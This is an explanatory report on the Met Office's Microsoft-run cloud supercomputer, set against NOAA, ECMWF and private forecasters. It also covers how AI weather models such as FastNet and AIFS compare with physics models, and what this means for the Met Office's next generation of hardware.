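ECMWF runs supercomputers and cloud services side by side in its own data centre in Bologna, Italy. The supercomputers produce the forecasts, and the cloud services, which include the European Weather Cloud, are for researchers, software developers and national weather services. ECMWF created the European Weather Cloud with EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, so that users could run their programs where the data is held instead of downloading it.

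In September 2026 Modigliani and colleagues gave guaranteed access and control as the main reasons why ECMWF keeps its supercomputers on site. Michael Hawkins, who heads ECMWF's supercomputing and cloud systems, said that for a time-critical service "computing cannot be treated as a best-effort resource". He also wanted to keep an important capability "under trusted European governance".

The need for guaranteed access is a good argument against relying on whatever machines a cloud has free. It barely applies to the Met Office's arrangement, because the supercomputers are dedicated to its work and Microsoft has to keep them available. Access could be more of a problem for NOAA, depending on what Google has agreed to reserve.

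NOAA is a US agency using a US company, so it has little reason to worry about foreign law. The Met Office, however, has put a US company in charge of machines that its warnings depend on, an arrangement that ECMWF wants to avoid. ECMWF also answers to many governments, and some might object to a supplier that others would accept.

ECMWF also has to share its supercomputers. It gives a quarter of the capacity to its member and cooperating states, which use it for regional models, national forecasts and research that they couldn't easily support alone. This gives small weather services another way to use a distant supercomputer without owning one. The arrangement is much like a cloud service, although the provider is a public body that its users jointly govern.

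### Smaller and private forecasters

Smaller organisations are the most likely to have run routine forecasts in a public cloud before 2025, because they need far less computing. For example, a forecaster covering an area 1,500 km square with a 3 km grid has 250,000 columns to model, which takes about 1,000 cores at 256 columns per core. If the time step shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, a two-day forecast takes about as many steps as the Met Office's six-day global one and should finish in a similar time. A company could rent that many cores for an hour or so, four times a day, and pay nothing between runs.

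Some private companies have gone further. Maxar, a US satellite company, was running a version of NOAA's global model on Amazon's cloud by about 2020 and selling the results. A commercial forecaster can start from observations and analyses that public agencies have already processed and choose which products to sell, and it has no legal duty to warn the public. The Met Office has to process the observations itself, run several models around the clock, issue the national warnings and support a large climate research programme. But the Met Office didn't include these differences in scale and purpose in its claim. Anyone who counts a large group of rented machines as "cloud supercomputing" could reasonably say that companies like Maxar did it first.

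### Which wording does the evidence support?

| Service | Owner of the hardware | Operator | Location | Shared or dedicated | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | Microsoft | Microsoft | Southern England | Dedicated supercomputers connected to a shared cloud | Forecasting since spring 2025 |
| NOAA, present system | GDIT | GDIT | Virginia and Arizona | Dedicated | Forecasting since June 2022 |
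| NOAA, next system | Google | Google, with GDIT's role unclear | Unconfirmed | Public cloud, with any reserved machines unconfirmed | Due to be complete by December 2027 |
| US Air Force | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Tennessee | Mainly for the Air Force | Launched in February 2021 |
| ECMWF | Unconfirmed | ECMWF | Bologna | Dedicated, with a quarter for member and cooperating states | In use, with separate cloud services |

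The Met Office's service was not the first fully managed supercomputing service for operational forecasting, because NOAA had one at least three years earlier. It could be called the first such cloud service only under a particular definition of "cloud".

The Met Office's Crays are fairly close to a private cloud, which serves a single customer, but so are NOAA's Dogwood and Cactus. If that is enough to make a supercomputer a cloud service, NOAA was first. A stricter definition would require shared machines that the customer can rent and give back as demand changes. The Met Office's Crays don't meet that definition, and NOAA could become the first large national weather service to use a system that does.

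The claim is strongest if "cloud supercomputing" means a dedicated supercomputer that a cloud company runs and connects to its other services. This is a reasonable meaning, and the connection matters in practice because the Met Office keeps its archive on the same cloud platform as its supercomputers and can rent ordinary Azure machines to analyse the data. By contrast, GDIT's service for NOAA is mainly a pair of supercomputers and their storage, and NOAA is leaving it partly to get the flexibility of a cloud.

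The words "weather and climate science" also support the Met Office's claim to be first. Dogwood and Cactus produce operational forecasts and support the development of new ones, but in 2022 NOAA had separate research supercomputers in four other states, with a combined speed of 18 petaflops. The Met Office designed its service for both operational forecasting and research. NOAA hopes that the move to Google will bring its operational and research computing closer together.

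It would be more accurate to say that the Met Office is the first major national weather service known to run its forecasts on a dedicated supercomputer owned and managed by a commercial cloud company. It became the first when its forecasts moved in spring 2025, and the move was completed in November 2026 with the addition of the archive. Charles Ewen's description of the system as "the only truly cloud-integrated scientific supercomputer" is harder to defend, because it covers every field of science and depends on what "truly" means.

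## What will AI forecasting and the next hardware change?

When the Met Office signed its contract with Microsoft in April 2021, physics models had no serious competition in forecasting the weather several days ahead. AI models began to rival them within about two years. The best AI models now beat them on many standard measures and produce a forecast in seconds or minutes, so it is less clear what kind of machine the Met Office will need when Microsoft replaces the current ones.

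### How an AI weather model works

A physics model calculates how the air will move, while an AI model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next. In training, developers give the AI model the weather from a past moment and have it predict the weather six hours later. A program compares the prediction with what happened and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the model can predict the next six hours from today's weather. For a ten-day forecast, it makes 40 six-hour predictions in a row, each starting from the previous one.

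FastNet, which the Met Office is developing with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, predicts the change over each step:

State in six hours = present state + predicted change

FastNet is a graph neural network. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*. Information passes between points on a mesh covering the globe, along short links between neighbours and long links between distant regions. The Met Office's 10 km physics model would need 3,600 four-minute steps to cover ten days, because air mustn't cross too many grid cells in one step. FastNet can step six hours at a time because it doesn't follow the air from cell to cell.

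Most of the training examples come from ERA5, a reanalysis. ECMWF made it by combining decades of observations with a physics model to reconstruct past weather everywhere, including places where nobody measured it. The years 1980 to 2022 provide about 63,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals.

*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) reports how many GPU-hours it took to train an experimental version of FastNet that forecasts the globe on a 31 km grid and the UK on a 1.5 km grid. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

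| Stage | What it trains | Past weather | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global forecasts on a 100 km grid | 1980–2022 | 540 |
| 2 | Global forecasts on a 30 km grid | 1980–2022 | 720 |
| 3a | Global and UK forecasts together | 2020–2022 | 800 |
| 3b | Forecasts of 2 to 12 steps in a row | 2020–2022 | 400 |

The total is 2,460 GPU-hours, or about three days on 16 to 64 GPUs. The team used Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol, not the Met Office's Azure system.

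A physics model needs the same amount of computing every time it runs. *Simulating weather and climate*, a set of Met Office slides by Belcher, puts the model run in the midnight forecast cycle at 45,000 cores for two hours. That is more than the main global forecast needs, so it probably includes the ensemble. The run occupies 2.5% of the Azure system and uses about 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity if the whole system draws 10 megawatts. Isambard-AI's GPUs draw at most about a kilowatt each, so training the experimental FastNet once would take up to 2,500 kilowatt-hours, as much as five midnight cycles. After that, each forecast takes very little electricity. The public version of FastNet runs on a single GPU, according to the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global*.

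The Met Office's *From data to decisions* reports a disagreement about AI's energy use at a Met Office event in 2026. Niall Robinson of NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, said that AI was "nothing but positive" for the energy needed to create a forecast. Michèle Weiland of EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, replied that training uses a great deal of energy. FastNet's energy use supports Robinson's view, since even 100 full training runs would use only about as much electricity as four months of physics forecasts at four cycles a day. But this comparison leaves out the energy ECMWF used to make ERA5, without which there would have been little to train on.

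Some of the saving also comes from a coarser grid. The public FastNet has a grid spacing of 104 km and 13 levels, compared with 10 km and 70 levels in the global physics model. By the eightfold rule, a physics model with a 104 km grid would need only about a thousandth of the computing of a 10 km one. Its forecasts would be much worse, but FastNet is remarkably accurate for a model with such a coarse grid.

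### Where AI forecasts stand in late 2026

ECMWF has gone furthest with AI forecasting among the big public forecasters in Europe. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has run operationally as a single forecast since February 2025 and as a 51-member ensemble since July 2025. Both run four times a day and forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF reports that, for most variables, AIFS has errors 5% to 15% lower than its physics model in the medium range, roughly three days to two weeks ahead.

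The second version of ECMWF's AI model went into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It added waves and snow cover, and ECMWF found that it forecast both better than the physics model did. On 4 December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

| Model | Grid spacing | Status | Compared with physics models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | About 30 km | Operational | Medium-range errors 5% to 15% lower for most variables |
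| FastNet 1.1 | 104 km | Research release | Better on most measures up to 7 days |
| Experimental FastNet | 1.5 km for the UK, 31 km elsewhere | Research | No full comparison of accuracy |

FastNet is at an earlier stage. *FastNet* (2025) reports that version 1.1 had smaller errors than the Met Office's global model for most combinations of variable and forecast length up to seven days. The main exception was the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, early in the forecast. Forecasters use that height to locate the large ridges and troughs that steer weather systems, so this exception matters. In July 2026 the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* described FastNet's accuracy more cautiously, as "comparable" to the global model's and better on some measures.

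FastNet's model card describes scoring it against ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid, about 167 km at the equator. A test that coarse doesn't measure the detail a 10 km model adds, and FastNet was also trained on ERA5. The comparison is fair for large weather patterns but can't show which model would better predict the wind in Plymouth. The Met Office is evaluating FastNet alongside its existing systems, and the model card rules out using the public release for warnings.

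NOAA has introduced its own suite, AIGFS, using a framework from Google DeepMind. NOAA expects it to cut the time for a global forecast from hours to seconds, according to Meteorological Technology International. Forecasters would still need accuracy scores to know how far to rely on it.

### Blurred storms and missing rain

AI weather models are usually trained in a way that favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing gusts of 80 mph to the one it hits and 40 mph to the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 mph in both towns the other half, so its squared errors for the two towns add up to 1,600 on average. A forecast of 60 mph for both towns is always wrong by 20 mph in each, for a total of 800. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours the 60 mph forecast,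 although neither town will have 60 mph gusts and the town that is hit wouldn't be properly warned.

FastNet's developers reduced this blurring by changing how they score predictions during training. Version 1.1 scores better when its predictions keep the right amount of variation at each scale, from continents down to the smallest features on its grid. The Met Office says this gave its predictions of Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Storm Ciarán in 2023 more realistic storm cores and higher, more accurate peak winds. The published images compare the new FastNet with the original and with ERA5, so they are better evidence that FastNet has improved than that it outperforms physics models. A hurricane's strongest winds can also lie within a ring narrower than one of FastNet's 104 km grid squares.

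Chappell and colleagues trained the UK version using wavelets, a mathematical way of splitting a map into patterns of different sizes, positions and directions, and compared each forecast pattern with the real one. They tested the result on every day of 2023 up to 21 December, using 114 UK weather stations. Ordinary training gave slightly smaller errors at exact locations, but wavelet training did better when the scoring allowed for small errors in position, especially for wind. It also produced sharper, heavier rain.

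Rain was still "a clear weakness" of every version, and all underestimated the heaviest rainfall, even when forecasting just a day ahead. The model also produces output only every six hours, while a summer thunderstorm can flood a street and disappear in less than two hours. Its internal mesh over the UK has a spacing of about 4 km, so it may capture less detail than its 1.5 km output grid suggests.

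Rain has been a problem for AI forecasting from the start. Some early models left it out, which the Met Office's head of AI said was "obviously not going to work in the UK" (Bovenizer, 2025, *The Met Office's AI boss on models without rain*). ECMWF says its operational ensemble produces tiny amounts of false rain in deserts, clouds with too little detail, and a spread between forecasts that is often too wide, which makes the ensemble less confident than it should be.

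Forecasts of rare events are harder to fix because models have few examples to learn from. A once-in-50-years storm at a particular place has a 58% chance of appearing in 43 years of ERA5, but only a 6% chance in the three years of detailed UK data. A model can learn something from similar storms elsewhere, but that helps less with flooding that depends on a particular valley or stretch of coast. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, calls rare but physically possible extremes "grey swan" events and says they are "exactly what we need to predict", according to AI Magazine (2026).

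### Does the Met Office still need a large CPU machine?

The Met Office says physics will stay central to its forecasting, with AI added in a "best blend". Charles Ewen told Computer Weekly in 2026 that AI was one tool among many, and that plans for using physics-based and AI models together were well advanced. The Met Office also says it will make operational changes only when the evidence is clear. It hasn't said what the blend will consist of.

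A sceptic could make a good case against buying many more CPUs. AI models already give better medium-range forecasts at a tiny fraction of the running cost. Extra computing is mostly useful for finer grids and larger ensembles, and AI can produce ensembles with very little computing. The Met Office's *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts* made this point in 2024, referring to "vast numbers of possible forecasts". If a few GPUs can produce 1,000 forecasts, it makes little sense to buy a machine three times as large to increase the number from 36 to 100. The Met Office could spend the money on weather instruments instead.

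One common reply is that AI models depend on physics models. Most of them rely on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses for both training and daily forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The UK version of FastNet was trained on analyses made with the Met Office's 1.5 km physics model.

The dependence also causes practical problems. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, the starting conditions for AIFS changed, and developers had to retrain it. The retrained AIFS still lost some skill, mostly in the Arctic, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. ECMWF is now producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

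This argument strongly supports keeping physics models but does much less to justify a very large machine. According to Belcher's slides, data assimilation in the midnight cycle uses 10,000 cores for half an hour, or 5,000 core-hours, compared with 90,000 for the forecasts that follow. A service that used physics only to estimate the present weather could run with far less computing.

Even that need may shrink. In November 2026 ECMWF began running AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations without a physics-based analysis, in real time. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it can capture significant weather events. But AI-DOP is a demonstration, and capturing some events is a much lower standard than matching AIFS every day.

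Routine forecasts use very little of the Met Office's machine. If each of the four daily cycles used as much computing time as the midnight cycle, they would take 380,000 core-hours a day in total, including assimilation. That is less than 1% of the roughly 43 million core-hours the Azure system supplies daily. Even if the UK models and other daily jobs made the total ten times as large, replacing every routine forecast with AI would free less than a tenth of the system.

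Most of the rest goes to research and climate work, where AI is harder to use. Weather data from 1980 to 2022 contains no examples of a world 3°C warmer, so the patterns a model learns from it may not hold in that world, although physical laws still will. Researchers can train an AI model on the output of a physics-based climate model, but somebody has to run the physics-based model first. The Met Office says its AI4Climate programme is exploring uses such as better treatment of small-scale processes. The Met Office expects supercomputers to remain essential for generating training data.

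Ewen said in 2025 that the question for researchers is "how much you can get", rather than how much computing they need, according to the Met Office. Such demand would fill a machine three times as large, but it isn't evidence that the extra results would be worth the price. Climate work accounts for only about a fifth of the benefits London Economics estimated for the Met Office, and much of the rest comes from forecasts. As AI takes over more of the forecasting, the case for a larger CPU machine will depend more on climate research, whose value is the hardest to measure.

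On balance, AI weakens the argument for expanding the supercomputer more than the argument for having one. ECMWF, for example, has a better AI model in daily use than the Met Office does, and it is still preparing to bring its next supercomputer into service.

### Chips designed for somebody else

For decades a weather service could replace its supercomputer every few years and get much more computing for the same money. Lawrence said at the 2026 event that this had "changed dramatically over the past two years". Selwood and Catlow give three reasons. Moore's law, the long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, is slowing, and demand has pushed up the prices of both silicon and electricity. They end their list with the question "AI a potential saviour?"

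AI is also part of the cause, since AI companies buy enormous numbers of chips and use a lot of power. Weiland said at the same event that AI, rather than scientific computing, now drives hardware development. Chip designers have good reason to add very fast, low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI. Weather models usually need more precise numbers and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

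A GPU works best when thousands of small units perform the same operation at once. Calculating air movement suits it reasonably well because every cell follows the same equations. Calculating clouds suits it less well because one column may contain a thunderstorm and the next clear air, which need different calculations. Moving data between a CPU and a GPU can also cancel much of the gain, so programmers have to convert nearly the whole model.

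Amdahl's law shows why partial conversion disappoints. Suppose programmers move 80% of a model's work to GPUs, which do it ten times as fast, and leave 20% on CPUs:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 3.6

With 95% of the work on GPUs, the speed-up would be 6.9.

### Momentum and its schedule

The Met Office began designing new software well before GPUs dominated the market, because it couldn't know which processors it would use. In the Unified Model, the instructions for dividing work among processors are mixed in with the science, so a new type of chip can mean rewriting code in many places. Its replacement, Momentum, separates the two. Scientists write the equations in Fortran, a long-established scientific programming language, and a tool called PSyclone generates the code that divides the work among processors.

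In principle, moving to GPUs then means changing PSyclone's instructions without changing the scientific code. But the atmosphere model is only one part of Momentum, which also includes separate ocean, sea-ice, chemistry and land models, some of which other organisations develop. The Met Office says work on the ocean and wave models combines making them run more efficiently on CPUs, adapting them to GPUs and planning for later hardware. Sellar (2025) lists GPU adaptation among the features of LFRic, the new atmospheric software, but that list doesn't show how fast LFRic runs.

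The only part of Momentum known to be in daily use is the software that processes observations for the global model. The first science packages to use LFRic will be GC6, for the globe, and RAL4, for regional forecasts, according to the Met Office's *Momentum*. The January 2026 upgrade introduced their predecessors, GC5 and RAL3. The Met Office has sometimes described Momentum as though it were already finished, for example by referring to "our operational Momentum Model" in its account of how it uses AI.

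| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| New observation software in daily use | January 2026 |
| Momentum ready for routine forecasts | 2027, or 2027/28 |
| Generation 2 | 2027/28 |
| Climate work fully moved to Momentum | Early 2030s |

The Met Office plans to start using Momentum for forecasts near the end of the present machine's life and then move it to the replacement, according to its *Next Generation Modelling Systems*. This keeps the software and hardware changes separate, as the Met Office also did when it moved to Azure.

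However, if Generation 2 arrives by March 2028, the Met Office will have only about 15 months to finish GC6 and RAL4, test them alongside the current models, switch over and then prepare to move again. Its last two major upgrades were more than three years apart. The Met Office could instead run the Unified Model on the new machines for a while, but only if those machines have enough CPUs.

### What is known about Generation 2

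Generation 2 is meant to have three times the capacity of Generation 1, subject to the market check in Microsoft's contract. The Science Museum reported that planning for 2027 was already under way.

Neither the Met Office nor Microsoft has announced how many CPUs and GPUs the new system will have. In May 2025 Ewen said "we don't know yet" how machine learning would add to the CPU-based service. In its account of the 2026 event, the Met Office wrote that GPUs "won't entirely replace CPUs", which rules out only a system with no CPUs. Selwood and Catlow list machine-learning work with Anemoi as part of the service's future. Anemoi is a software toolkit for building AI weather models that ECMWF and FastNet's developers both use.

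The schedule for Momentum makes a machine made up mostly of GPUs unlikely. The Generation 2 contract ends in 2032 unless the Met Office extends it. If climate research doesn't finish moving to Momentum until the early 2030s, some of it will still use the Unified Model, which needs CPUs, for most of that contract.

AI alone wouldn't require many GPUs either. At a hypothetical £3 per GPU-hour, training the experimental FastNet once would cost about £7,400, and the Met Office could rent GPUs from Azure when it needed them. Larger models and constant experiments would cost far more, but it could still rent the GPUs. A large permanent set of GPUs would make most sense if Momentum ran well on them.

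Tripling the capacity with CPUs looks technically possible. AMD already sells server chips with 192 cores, three times as many as the Milan chips probably in use now. But they draw up to 500 watts each, compared with up to 280 for standard 64-core Milan chips. Replacing the chips one for one would raise the processors' maximum power demand from about 8 megawatts to 14. Under the fixed price, Microsoft would bear most of the extra cost.

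Microsoft's choice between CPUs and GPUs could depend on how the contract measures the threefold increase. The Met Office defined the first increase by the amount of forecasting work completed. GPUs will add almost nothing to the score if the tests for Generation 2 use the Unified Model, but they could add a lot if the tests use Momentum and it runs well on them. Microsoft originally allowed 15 months from contract to service for Generation 1 and took about four years. Even on the 15-month timetable, it would have to order the new machines by about the start of 2027 to have them running by the end of March 2028.
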